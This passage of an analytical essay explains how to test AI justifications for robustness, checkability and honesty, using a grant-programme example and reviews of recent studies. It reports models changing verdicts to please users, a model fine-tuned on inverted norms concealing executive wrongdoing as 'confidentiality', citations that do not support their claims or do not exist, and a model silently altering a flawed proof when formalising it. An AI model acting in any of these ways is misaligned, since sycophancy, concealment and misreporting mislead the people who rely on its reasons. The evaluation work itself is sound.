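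Other philosophers, including Gerald Gaus, drop the requirement of shared premises and allow people to accept the same rule for different reasons. A thrifty taxpayer and an environmental campaigner, for example, might both support a repair workshop. This view is awkward for AI systems because it seems to permit giving each reader whichever reason she likes best. One safeguard is to show each reader the reasons the model gave the others. If the taxpayer and the campaigner still accept the decision after seeing both reasons, the model only selected which reason to give each reader. If the reasons are incompatible, the model gave at least one of them to please its reader.

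Whoever decides which objections are "reasonable" can dismiss the inconvenient ones. The standard is still useful for assessing a stated reason, because applying it requires the assessor to name the people who would have to accept the reason.

### Changing everything except the facts

The checks on consistency described earlier compared cases with different facts. To find out whether a reason depends on a point of view, an assessor keeps the facts fixed and changes what surrounds them:

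1. List the facts of the case, and keep them identical in every version.
2. Run the original version several times to see how much the answers vary on their own.
3. Change one thing, such as the reader's stated opinion, the wording, the order of the arguments or the norm that the instructions prescribe. Run this version several times too.
4. Compare the outputs, and then compare the stated reasons, even where the outputs agree.
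5. Check that the change really added no evidence.

| What the assessor changes | What should stay the same | What may properly change |
|---|---|---|
| The reader's opinion | The output and its main grounds | Which true points come first |
| The wording | The output and the reason | The style of the answer |
| The order of the arguments | The output and the reason | Nothing of substance |
| The prescribed norm | The facts the model reports | The output, if the reason names the norm |

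The fourth step matters because the model can give different reasons for the same output. Suppose it rejects the workshop for every reader, but tells one reader that the group isn't self-reliant and another that the project does too little for the poorest residents. The assessor can then change the fact cited in each reason, as in the earlier check on matching funds, to see whether either change affects the output.

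### Retelling a quarrel

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) applied this method to 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in eleven ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or gave no verdict. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all 100 kept the central conflict.

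A smaller sample of posts tested changes to the way the researchers asked for the verdict.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Trivial edits, such as a remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| Added cues, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| Retelling without the forum's language, in the first or third person | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
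| Moving the instructions to the system prompt, which the model reads before the user's message | 22.5% |
| Giving the post with no instructions | 55.0% |

Trivial edits probably had some effect on the models' verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat that effect as noise, because three runs on the same unaltered post gave differing verdicts for 8.3 per cent of posts. That baseline is too high, since three runs have more chances to differ from each other than a single new run has to differ from their majority. The effect is clearest for GPT-4.1, where trivial edits changed 7.3 per cent of verdicts, although its three runs differed on only 3.9 per cent of unaltered posts.

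The researchers attribute the much larger effect of retelling to the point of view. But the original posts were already in the first person, and the first-person retellings still changed 21.3 per cent of verdicts. Those versions instead altered the forum's vocabulary, including the closing question, which became "Am I at fault?" Someone can behave obnoxiously without being at fault, so the two questions may deserve different answers. Third-person retellings changed 27.3 per cent of verdicts, so switching to the third person may account for only a small part of the effect.

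The figures also don't support the study's claim that how the question is asked matters more than how the story is told, because they come from samples with different mixes of verdicts. In the full set of posts, 55.6 per cent of the original verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts were the most stable. The smaller sample had equal numbers of the four main verdicts, so a larger share of its cases were unstable.

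The last figure in the table is also less reliable because, without instructions, the models gave free-form advice that another model had to translate into a verdict. When two people translated a sample that included many ambiguous answers, they agreed only 66.1 per cent of the time. Still, translation errors alone are unlikely to explain why the share of verdicts blaming the narrator fell from 38.2 per cent with instructions to 9.2 per cent without them.

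In one post, a man wrote that his girlfriend, who often suffers severe anxiety after drinking caffeine, had asked him for Earl Grey. He tried to nudge her out of it, and she felt judged. Three of the four models blamed no one in response to the original post. When his closing question was changed to "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Claude called him "paternalistic" in its explanation.

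His confidence might be slight evidence about his character. But "paternalistic" describes how he treated his girlfriend, which was the same in both versions. If it is a good reason to blame him in the second version, it was also a good reason to blame him in the first. A stated reason fails this test when the verdict changes between versions but the fact offered to support it does not.

The case also shows that easily swayed models don't always side with the narrator. Across the whole study, lines in which narrators defended themselves raised the share of verdicts blaming them by 1.9 percentage points. Models that write out long reasoning before answering were also affected, changing 19.4 per cent of verdicts on the smaller sample.

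### When a new argument should change the answer

A system that never changed its answer would pass most of these tests, but it would make a bad judge. Courts hear both sides because either might have a point that the judge has missed. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, therefore look for a balance in which a legal decision-maker is open to argument but doesn't let the more skilful advocate win regardless of the merits.

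The researchers used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed, so no answer was uncontroversially right. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words each. Twenty models, counting different reasoning settings of the same model separately, then decided the cases after reading the facts and one argument from each side. Advocates were assigned to sides at random, so if arguments could not sway a deciding model, each advocate should win about half the time.

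The stronger advocate won between 58 and 70 per cent of the time on average, depending on the decider, and between 63 and 91 per cent in the most lopsided pairings. We can't tell from the win rates alone whether the deciders were responding properly to better arguments or were swayed by better writing.

Some of the other tests are more revealing. One reversed the order in which the deciders read the two sides. Another gave them only an argument against the answer they had reached on their own, either in a new prompt or as a user's reply to that answer.

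| Deciding model | Result changed when the order changed | Switched after an argument in a fresh prompt | Switched after an argument in reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 82% | 77% |

GPT-5-nano had looked the least persuadable because the better advocate gained the smallest advantage with it. These results suggest that it was too erratic to tell the arguments apart. Claude's result is the clearest sign of pliability. Claude switched five times as often when the argument came as a reply to its own answer, and since the facts and the kind of argument were the same in both settings, the argument's content can't explain the difference.

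The results on order are a little less certain than they look. Suttle and Lillis compared them with how consistent the models' answers were when the models read no arguments. Running each pair of arguments twice in the same order would have been a fairer comparison, because reading two opposing arguments might make any answer less consistent.

The researchers tested whether content mattered by having an advocate argue against itself, giving only one side a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. The side with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, though the difference was statistically significant in only one. Better legal points therefore seem to have helped, but this test can't establish by how much. Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments, but they agreed on only 100, so their judgments didn't settle whether content mattered.

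An assessor can separate these influences more directly. Suppose the workshop's members object to their rejection, and the programme shows the model one of these replies:

- "Three local firms have promised us money for next year." This adds a fact.
- "Your programme funds one-year projects, so it shouldn't matter whether we last." This adds an argument about facts the model already had.
- "We strongly disagree and are very disappointed." This adds neither.

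The first two replies may properly change the output, but the third shouldn't. If the model changes its output after the second reply, it should be able to identify the premise it has dropped, in this case that a project must last. It should also apply the correction to other applicants it rejected for the same reason.

The assessor can then attribute the argument to a rival applicant, or replace it with an equally confident sentence that contains no argument. If the model changes its answer just as often in response to the replacement, the argument wasn't what changed it. If the model accepts the argument only when the user makes it, its answer depends on who is speaking. This can be legitimate, since an expert's word can be evidence, but being the user doesn't make someone an expert on whether a workshop will last.

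### Changing the norm

An assessor can also keep the case the same and change the values the model applies to it. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues did this in *Follow the Norm* (2026), using system prompts and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on chosen examples). For each of three fairly small models, they fine-tuned one version on rules of thumb about fairness and cheating and another on inverted rules that GPT-5-mini wrote.

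The models then responded to 100 dilemmas about whether to reveal or conceal something, such as favouritism in hiring. Two researchers classified a sample of the reasons without knowing which version had written them. The original version of LLaMA-3.2-11B cited rules and professional limits 40 per cent of the time and moral principles such as honesty another 40 per cent. The version trained on inverted rules cited self-interest 85 per cent of the time. Every version of LLaMA cited moral principles 100 per cent of the time when a system prompt called for honesty and fairness, and the original version cited self-interest 85 per cent of the time when given a negative prompt.

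Each condition had only 20 answers, so the true rate behind the 85 per cent figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 64 to 95 per cent. The effect also varied between models. About 70 per cent of Qwen-3.5-9B's reasons remained moral after the same training. Pixtral-12B shifted to self-interest in about 65 per cent of its answers, but its answers were often incoherent.

In one dilemma, the original LLaMA revealed that executives had interfered with an investigation, and cited transparency and fairness. The version trained on inverted rules stated that the investigation had found nothing, "to maintain confidentiality and avoid reputational damage". A reader who saw only the second answer might think confidentiality was an ordinary professional reason.

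The study's labels depend heavily on the outlook of the person who assigns them. Its design describes confidentiality as the safety goal in these dilemmas, but its results treat concealment as the misaligned choice. One reason presented as self-interested mentions protecting an employee's privacy. Someone who puts loyalty or privacy first could classify several of these reasons differently.

A model may be right to change its reasons when its instructions change. If the grant programme tells it to favour self-reliant groups, it should do so. This becomes a problem when applicants don't know about the instruction and read the reason as a neutral assessment of their project. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that systems disclose which norms are active. A justification could do this in one sentence, such as "This programme gives priority to groups that can raise their own money."

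### Training a model to argue well

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested whether training a model to argue better also makes it harder to sway. They used a small version of Google's Gemma 4 and 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, with a logic program to check that the duties in each dilemma conflicted. The model argued every dilemma from each of five ethical theories, writing eight answers each time. It then compared the answers in pairs, in both orders, and the training rewarded the answers whose arguments the model preferred.

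| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect, hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model gave more direct advice, and the order of the options affected it less. But it still sided with whichever party to a conflict told the story, about as often as before. It also accepted the user's framing slightly more often. A test that only reversed the options would have shown the improvement but neither of these problems.

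De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts uses the premise that is easiest to find, which is the one in the prompt. They haven't tested this explanation. Showing the untrained model four carefully chosen example answers had a similar but stronger effect. The order of the options then changed only 2.1 per cent of its verdicts, and its verdicts favoured the storyteller less often, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0 per cent of cases.

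The study's subtitle fairly calls the trained model "pliable", but training made it only slightly more so. The share of framings accepted rose by only 2.3 percentage points when the models scored their own answers, and by 4.3 points when a larger model scored them. The researchers trained only one size of model, and trained each variant once. The result is good evidence that making a model steady under one kind of change needn't make it steady under another, but it gives little evidence of how large models would respond to the same training.

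### A reason that never changes

Suppose the grant model passes every test by rejecting the workshop no matter who is reading, how the application words its facts, or which side speaks first, and it always explains that public money should go to self-reliant groups. This reason is consistent, but it still rests on a contested value. The model may have absorbed that value in training. If so, the value was present in every version of the test, and comparing the versions could not have revealed it.

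The fine-tuning experiment shows that training can instill such values. In all three models, the words about self-interest and helping others that were common in the training examples also tended to be common in the answers. This was also true of the versions trained on ordinary fairness norms. The models may partly have been imitating style. But a model that had learned only the ordinary norms could give the same reason every time, and a reader who shared those norms might never notice them.

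An assessor can reveal the value behind a verdict by changing the norm the model is told to apply. If the model is told to give priority to need and then makes a good case for funding the workshop from the same facts, the original verdict depended on a choice of values that the facts don't settle. If the model keeps its original verdict, the assessor still doesn't know whether that verdict is right or the model just failed to adapt.

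Asking other models helps only partly, because they may have learned from much of the same text. Kant's experiment calls for other people, preferably some who don't share the outlook in question. The programme could ask the workshop's members whether self-reliance should count at all, separately from whether they like the decision. If they agree that it should but argue that they are self-reliant, they can dispute the verdict by a standard both sides accept. If they reject the value itself, the programme has to defend it to them, and can't do so by pointing out that the model always gives the same answer.

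## Finding out whether other people can check a reason

The workshop's members can argue about self-reliance because they have the model's stated reason. They could do much less with the earlier rejection, "In my experience, applications with this tone usually fail", because they couldn't check that reason.

### Four obstacles

Suppose the model writes that most repair workshops close within a year, and cites no source. Anybody could look into this claim, but the members don't know where to start. They need a citation precise enough to let them find the passage and see whether it supports the claim.

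Asking for a source doesn't help when the evidence is private to the system, as in "I sensed a lack of commitment". Nobody else can examine such evidence, and a model under pressure to produce a source may invent one. The model has to replace its private evidence with something public, such as a description of the tone that suggested a lack of commitment, which the programme can look for in its own records. If the records support the claim, the model's "experience" no longer matters. If the model can't offer anything public, the assessor should give the remark no weight.

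A reader may also lack the time or skill to check an argument even when all its evidence is on the page. If the model justifies its rejection with a sixty-page financial forecast, the members need help checking it, perhaps from an accountant or a program that recalculates the totals. The model could also point out the few assumptions on which the forecast depends. A short summary is easier to read, but the reader can't check the argument if the summary omits the steps.

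Finally, the model's provider may withhold the reasoning trace. Henselmans and colleagues, for example, found that GPT-5.4's trace was encrypted. The provider can fix this by disclosing the trace, if necessary only to an independent examiner who can keep its secrets. Without the trace, the members can still check a justification that sets out every figure and step, though they won't know whether it is faithful. But if the model rejects the workshop "after a detailed risk analysis" that appears only in the trace, they can't examine the reason.

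### Checkable and true

An assessor who calls a reason uncheckable means that readers have to take it on trust, not that it is false. "The treasurer has secretly decided to resign" may be true even if only the treasurer can confirm it. A claim that is easy to check, such as "The building has no fire exit", may still be false.

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), the philosopher Karl Popper started from Kant's idea that a justification is objective if anybody can, in principle, test and understand it. Popper thought that nobody could fully justify a scientific theory, because a later test might refute it. But people can test one another's theories, and he held that this is what makes scientific statements objective. A scientist's feeling of certainty, however strong, is only a fact about her and doesn't support the statement she feels certain about.

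Popper thought that investigators stop testing when they reach statements they can all readily accept. These statements aren't a final foundation, because if someone disputes one, investigators can test it too. The programme and the workshop might stop at the balance on a bank statement, but if someone suspects a forgery, they can ring the bank.

His standard is too lenient for an applicant, because she can't test a claim that takes a laboratory and a year to check, even if it is testable in principle. A reason also isn't better supported just because it can be tested. A model could fill a justification with precise, checkable claims that are false, and it would look better than an honest one until somebody checked.

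### When a cited source doesn't support the claim

Suppose the model does cite a source for its claim that most repair workshops close within a year. The members open the report and read that half the workshops in one city closed within three years. The source exists and is about the right subject, but it doesn't support the claim.

AI systems' medical answers seem to have often cited sources that didn't fully support them. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025), Wu and colleagues put 800 questions to seven models and checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and cited sources. Depending on the model, the sources failed to fully support between 50 and 90 per cent of the responses. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of individual statements were unsupported. These figures are a reason to open the sources, but they don't estimate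 how often today's systems get citations wrong, because newer models may do better.

A statement can be true even if its citation doesn't support it, because the model may have learned the fact elsewhere and then cited a convenient page. The reader still has no evidence for the statement. When the citation does support it, the reader has learned only what the source says, and may need to check whether the source is right.

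### When the evidence is the model's own state

The reason "I sensed a lack of commitment" describes the model as well as the applicants. Researchers can sometimes check whether a model's descriptions of itself are true. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic planted a concept in a model by adding a matching pattern to its internal activity. He then asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Because he had planted the concept, he knew the right answer. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models in the test, detected and named the concept in only about 20 per cent of trials, even at the most favourable setting.

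So a model can sometimes report its own state correctly, but it often fails to notice states it is in. The method also works only for states that researchers can create or measure, and nobody has a measurement for checking a report like "I sensed a lack of commitment".

Reports of confidence are easier to test, because the answers they describe are right or wrong. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) used three measures of confidence, including a number that the model reported. They rewrote the least confident answers to sound doubtful and tested whether this helped readers spot errors. If low confidence were a good sign of error, hedging only the least confident answers should have worked best. In most settings, hedging every answer or none worked best, and the gain was usually tiny. The three models were small, so larger models' confidence may be a better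 guide to their mistakes. Zhu and colleagues also cite Mayne and colleagues, who found that leading models have some privileged knowledge of themselves but that this does not produce justifications others can verify.

Even if an instrument confirmed that the model was in the state it calls sensing a lack of commitment, this would count against the workshop only if groups that put the model in that state tend to fail. The programme would need its own records to find out whether they do.

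### Whether a justification helps readers catch errors

A reader with a full justification in front of her still has to decide whether to believe the answer. Zhu and colleagues measure how well the justification equips her to do this, and call the property error verifiability. (Predicting the model's other answers from its explanation, as in Hong and Roth's study, is a different task.)

A rater, who may be a person or a model, first judges whether an answer is correct without seeing the justification. A rater then judges it with the justification. The researchers know the right answers, so they can sort the cases into four groups by whether the model's answer was right and whether the rater accepted it before seeing the justification. The last column gives invented results.

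| Group | Model's answer | Verdict without the justification | Share of verdicts that are right with the justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive (FP) | Wrong | Accepted | 0.60 |
| True negative (TN) | Wrong | Rejected | 0.80 |
| False negative (FN) | Right | Rejected | 0.70 |
| True positive (TP) | Right | Accepted | 0.95 |

The score, which the researchers call balanced verifiability, is the plain average of the four shares:

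v_bal = (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP) / 4

Here it is (0.60 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.95) / 4 = 0.7625.

A reader who accepts every answer gives a correct verdict only when the answer is right, so she scores (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time, so are her verdicts, even though she never catches an error. Her score stays at 0.5 however accurate the model is, because each group counts equally whatever its size. A reader who ignores the justification and repeats her first verdict also scores 0.5, because she keeps both her correct verdicts and her mistakes.

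The score requires known answers, so the grant programme could calculate it for factual claims in the justifications, such as a claim that an application lists other income, but not for the question of which projects deserve money.

### What the study found

The researchers tested seven models on two sets of mathematics problems and three sets of factual questions. Three small models acted as raters in nearly all of these tests. The raters judged only the justifications that users would see, not any hidden reasoning.

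In the one experiment with people, 19 university students judged answers to 40 competition mathematics problems, ten from each of the four groups. Each student judged eight answers with justifications and eight without, and never saw the same problem twice. Their accuracy was 0.836 without justifications and 0.809 with them.

Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that justifications can hurt. But the gap is about four of the 152 judgements that 19 students made in each condition, so chance could easily have produced it, and the researchers report no significance test. The result does make a large benefit unlikely for readers like these students, who may not be typical. To join the study, they had to show that they could judge a model's worked solutions and find the step where a solution went wrong.

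Justifications raised the AI raters' accuracy from 0.550 to 0.848 when the raters had to answer at once, but only from 0.850 to 0.908 when they could reason first. Justifications seem to be most useful to readers who couldn't have worked out the answer alone.

For the main scores, the researchers let the AI raters reason before judging a bare answer but made them respond immediately when they saw the justification. They chose this setup because it matched the students' judgements best. But the score doesn't isolate the justification's effect, because the two verdicts also differ in whether the rater could reason first.

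More accurate models tended to score lower. On school arithmetic problems, the small model Llama-3.1-8B was right 77.9 per cent of the time and scored 0.804, while DeepSeek-V3 was right 95.9 per cent of the time and scored 0.569. Raters who had first accepted a wrong answer from DeepSeek recognised the error in only 7.3 per cent of cases when shown its justification. One exception was Llama 4 Maverick, which solved 90.3 per cent of the competition problems and had the highest score of the seven models on that set, 0.833.

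One explanation is that better models write more convincing defences of their mistakes. Another is that better models make mistakes only on harder questions, where the raters struggle too. Sorting cases by the first verdict only partly corrects for this difference in difficulty. To separate the explanations, the researchers could have several models justify the same wrong answers and see which model's justifications fool the most raters.

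The study also concludes that post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, changes verifiability little. Its detailed figures show more improvement than this suggests. The finished assistant scored higher than the raw model in all eight comparisons, by 0.053 to 0.128. Most of the gain came from raters getting better at recognising right answers. In every comparison, they got slightly worse at rejecting wrong answers that they had also rejected without the justification. Persuasive errors therefore remain a concern, even though the overall scores improved.

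### Two remedies that add information

Rewriting a justification to make it clearer for readers does not correct its false steps. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite justifications as numbered steps, in formal prose, or in simpler language. On the school arithmetic problems, all three styles lowered the score for every model tested.

Two methods worked better, by adding information that the original justification lacked:

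- For mathematics, a model compared the answer with several alternative answers to the same question. It then rewrote the justification to expose the points where they disagreed. Scores rose by between 0.024 and 0.083.
- For factual questions, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each claim. The rewritten justification marked any claim that the checker thought false or couldn't verify. Scores rose by between 0.026 and 0.086.

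The comparison method gave no consistent benefit on factual questions. Disagreement between two calculations often exposes a mistake, but several answers to a factual question can contain the same error.

Fact-checking comes close to telling the reader the verdict. A note saying that a claim is false helps her reject the answer, but she then depends on the checker and will accept its errors. For the grant model, the note would be better if it included the evidence, such as the page of the application that shows other income, so that the members could check the note too.

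### What a formal proof lets readers check

Mathematics offers a way to delegate checking without relying on another opinion. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* puts the total at 722, in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. Nobody has time to read them all closely, and few people have the skill to follow any given one. Earlier that year, OpenAI had written in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review.

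Many of the manuscripts come with a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. This version states the theorem and spells out the proof in enough detail for a computer to confirm that every step follows. The author can leave a gap marked with the word "sorry" or add extra assumptions, but a reader can look for both. Anyone who trusts Lean can then accept the formal theorem without understanding its proof. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

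Machine-checkable proofs can save a lot of reading. In August, OpenAI published ten results in 249 pages, each with a formal proof that a machine can re-check, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Someone who wants to know only whether the theorems are true can let a computer check the proofs and concentrate on what the formal theorems state.

A day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the error invalidated a central argument and a construction that two dependent manuscripts used. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts. The three withdrawn manuscripts came from a cluster without Lean proofs, as the blogger thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI*. A computer check would have rejected a proof with a false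 sign. Experts found this error, so people could check at least some of the written proofs.

### Where the formal proof stops

Lean checks the formal theorem, but someone who understands both languages has to confirm that it means the same as the English one. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet done this.

Even when the two statements match, the checked proof may not be the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their deliberately wrong proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, to translate the proof into Lean. The model used the correct factorisation,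 (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead, and Lean accepted the result. A reader told only that the proof had passed would have more confidence in a bad argument.

Here, the theorem is the output and the written proof is the justification. The Lean check supports the theorem, but it supports the written proof only if that proof matches the one Lean checked.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a proof that OpenAI announced in September, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. At one point, the written proof states that four extra derivatives of a function are enough to establish a bound, but the closest Lean theorem requires five, so it proves less. The researchers do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and a weaker intermediate step can still lead to the same final theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the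 Lean code does reflect a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

A faithful translation has to resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose, and the same researchers prove that no computer program can do this for every possible text. Their result doesn't prevent anyone from comparing one paper with its code. GPT-6 Astra itself identified the mismatch over derivatives in under four minutes, after the researchers told it which part of the proof concerned them.

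Lean also can't check whether a valid proof uses someone else's idea without credit, or whether a theorem is important. OpenAI writes in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its model formalised every argument in the August release, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used earlier ideas without properly citing them.

A certificate also doesn't help people understand a proof. Infobae reports that a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee couldn't follow the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. If that manuscript had a Lean version, he could rely on the theorem but still couldn't explain why it holds or adapt the argument to another problem. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted on the release said its involvement was not a validation. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate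 de un model AI* reports that the group describes publication as a first step towards human understanding.

### Reasoning that the provider keeps back

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* includes only ten summaries of how the model reached its results. This hardly matters for checking the theorems, because a complete proof doesn't depend on how anyone found it. The missing reasoning matters more for checking claims about the model, such as OpenAI's statement that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent, which Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Outsiders can't confirm this by repeating the process until OpenAI releases the model. According to Infobae, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would let outsiders study where it goes wrong.

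OpenAI also withheld a 1,147-page proof in late October, when it announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework for particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the proof and wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. Review before publication could keep other mathematicians from building on a mistake, but until the proof is public, they can judge the claim only by the reputations of OpenAI and the committee.

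A grant programme may have better grounds for secrecy. Suppose its model rejected the workshop after comparing it with other groups' confidential accounts. The programme shouldn't publish those accounts, but it could let an independent auditor read them and repeat the comparison. The members would still have to trust the auditor, so they should have a say in choosing one.

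## Choosing judges and measuring their reliability

The choice of auditor to read the confidential accounts affects what the audit can find. An accountant would notice if the model had misread a balance sheet but might never ask whether durability should matter so much, which is the first thing the workshop's members would ask.

### What different judges can see

The grant programme could ask four kinds of judge to assess the claim that the workshop would close when the money ran out.

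| Judge | Can usually assess | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | Whether the reason is clear and bears on the decision | Invented evidence, and faults that only specialists recognise |
| An adviser to small businesses | Whether workshops like this tend to close, and what the model left out | Values that the profession takes for granted |
| The workshop's members | Whether the facts about them are right, and whether they could accept the value behind the reason | The case for rival applicants |
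| AI judges | Whether hundreds of reasons fit a rubric or contradict themselves | Facts missing from the text, and errors they share with the model they are judging |

The programme should put each question to the judges who can answer it, rather than average everyone's marks. If the adviser knows that such workshops usually survive, the reason is doubtful, however clear the public finds it. The programme also needs more than one expert, because experts disagree, as the two law graduates in Suttle and Lillis's study often did.

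### When judges know or guess the author

Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, asked 129 students at a Chinese university to rate the logic of two unlabelled passages on the same topic. A student had written one, and Baidu's chatbot Wenxin Yiyan had written the other. When the researchers asked afterwards which passage the AI had written, about nine in ten chose correctly. Removing the author's name may therefore not prevent judges from recognising AI writing.

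Eighty of the students had first heard a 30-minute lecture on logical argument. They gave the AI passage 3.46 out of 5 and the student's passage 3.78. The other 49 gave 3.56 and 4.20. The lecture may have made listeners more critical of the student's passage, but the two groups were also at different levels, with undergraduates in the lecture group and students taking master's courses in the other.

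Cun and colleagues conclude that people's ratings follow their existing opinion of AI's logic. In a second survey, of 233 students, that opinion was a better predictor of which passage they preferred than their views on AI's style or creativity were. But the direction of the effect is unclear. As the table of averages is labeled, students who preferred the AI passage had a lower opinion of AI's logic, 3.46 against 3.76 on a six-point scale. The researchers imply the reverse in their text, so the labels may be swapped. The study also used only one pair of passages and always showed the AI passage first.

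Experiments that assign authorship labels give a cleaner test because they can change the supposed author while keeping the text the same. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) studied how people judge fallacies and found that participants trusted comments more when they were labeled as human-written than when they were labeled as AI-written. The difference was about six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and it appeared even though most participants had experience with AI.

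Labels don't always have this effect. In a preregistered experiment, Todasco and Cesare (2026, *Know Your Author*) showed 254 people a story of about 200 words, labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written or with no author named. The labels made no systematic difference to average ratings, perhaps because a reader needs to trust the author of an argument more than the author of a story. But people who liked AI were more willing to recommend the stories labelled as AI-written, so a panel can look unbiased on average while individual judges lean in opposite directions.

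In another experiment, reported in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people preferred AI-written relationship advice no matter which author the label named. But 31 per cent of participants failed a recall check, so many may not have taken in the label.

AI judges need the same precaution. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), models compared AI-written and human-written stories. They chose the AI-written story 47.8 per cent of the time when the labels were correct, and 64.1 per cent when the labels credited it to a human. Replacing the original labels with "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" produced a similar gap, so loaded wording wasn't the cause. These were judgements of literary style, and the effect on judgements of arguments could be larger or smaller.

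### Confidence without accuracy

A justification can also make a judge surer of an output without making her better at telling whether it is right. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's own confidence, people judged its accuracy better. (The 19 students in Zhu and colleagues' experiment didn't judge answers more accurately with justifications either.)

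Evidence that looks solid can have the same effect. The AI passage in Cun and colleagues' study cited research that did not exist, and students who preferred it praised its concrete evidence. The students had nothing to check the citations against while rating.

An assessor can measure how a justification affects judges by asking them for a verdict and a confidence level before they read it, and again afterwards. If their average confidence on questions with known answers rises from 60 to 80 per cent but they are still right only 60 per cent of the time, the justification has persuaded them without improving their verdicts. If both figures rise to 80 per cent, it has helped them judge correctly.

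### Can a model recognise a bad reason for a right answer?

AI judges would be more useful if they could tell a good reason from a bad one when the answer is right either way. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models on explanations the models had written. For example, a model might have to answer that two plus two is four and defend the answer with faulty arithmetic. The same model then saw its answer and explanation again and had to say whether the answer was right but the reasoning wrong.

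| What the model had to write | How often it later agreed that it had done so |
|---|---|
| Right answer, right reason | 83% |
| Right answer, wrong reason | 79% |
| Wrong answer, wrong reason | 90% |
| Right answer, incomplete reason | 46% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent in each row. On right answers with wrong reasons, GPT-4o agreed with itself every time, while the newer GPT-5 did so only 47 per cent of the time. GPT-5 isn't necessarily the worse judge, because it may have failed to put real mistakes in its explanations rather than failed to spot them. A model could also score perfectly by always answering "yes", since that was the matching answer to every question in the table. The models as a group can't have done that, or they would have scored much higher on incomplete reasons.

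The low score for incomplete reasons is harder to interpret than it looks, because the prompt's example of an incomplete explanation is actually complete. In the example, the model must pick the prime number from 9, 10, 11 and 12, and the explanation is that only 11 isn't divisible by 2 or 3. Mancoridis and Hitzig write that one should also rule out 5. But every composite number below 25 is divisible by 2 or 3, so the explanation is enough to show that 11 is prime, and it also eliminates the other three options. A model that wrote a similar explanation and later refused to call it incomplete would be right but would score lower on the test.

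The test also doesn't show whether models are worse at judging their own work than other models' work, because every model judged only itself. One could find out by giving all ten models the same set of flawed explanations, with the names removed. Mancoridis and Hitzig cite earlier studies in which AI judges favoured their own writing, which is a reason not to let a model mark itself. They also cite studies in which leading models made many of the same mistakes, which limits how much using a different model as the judge can help.

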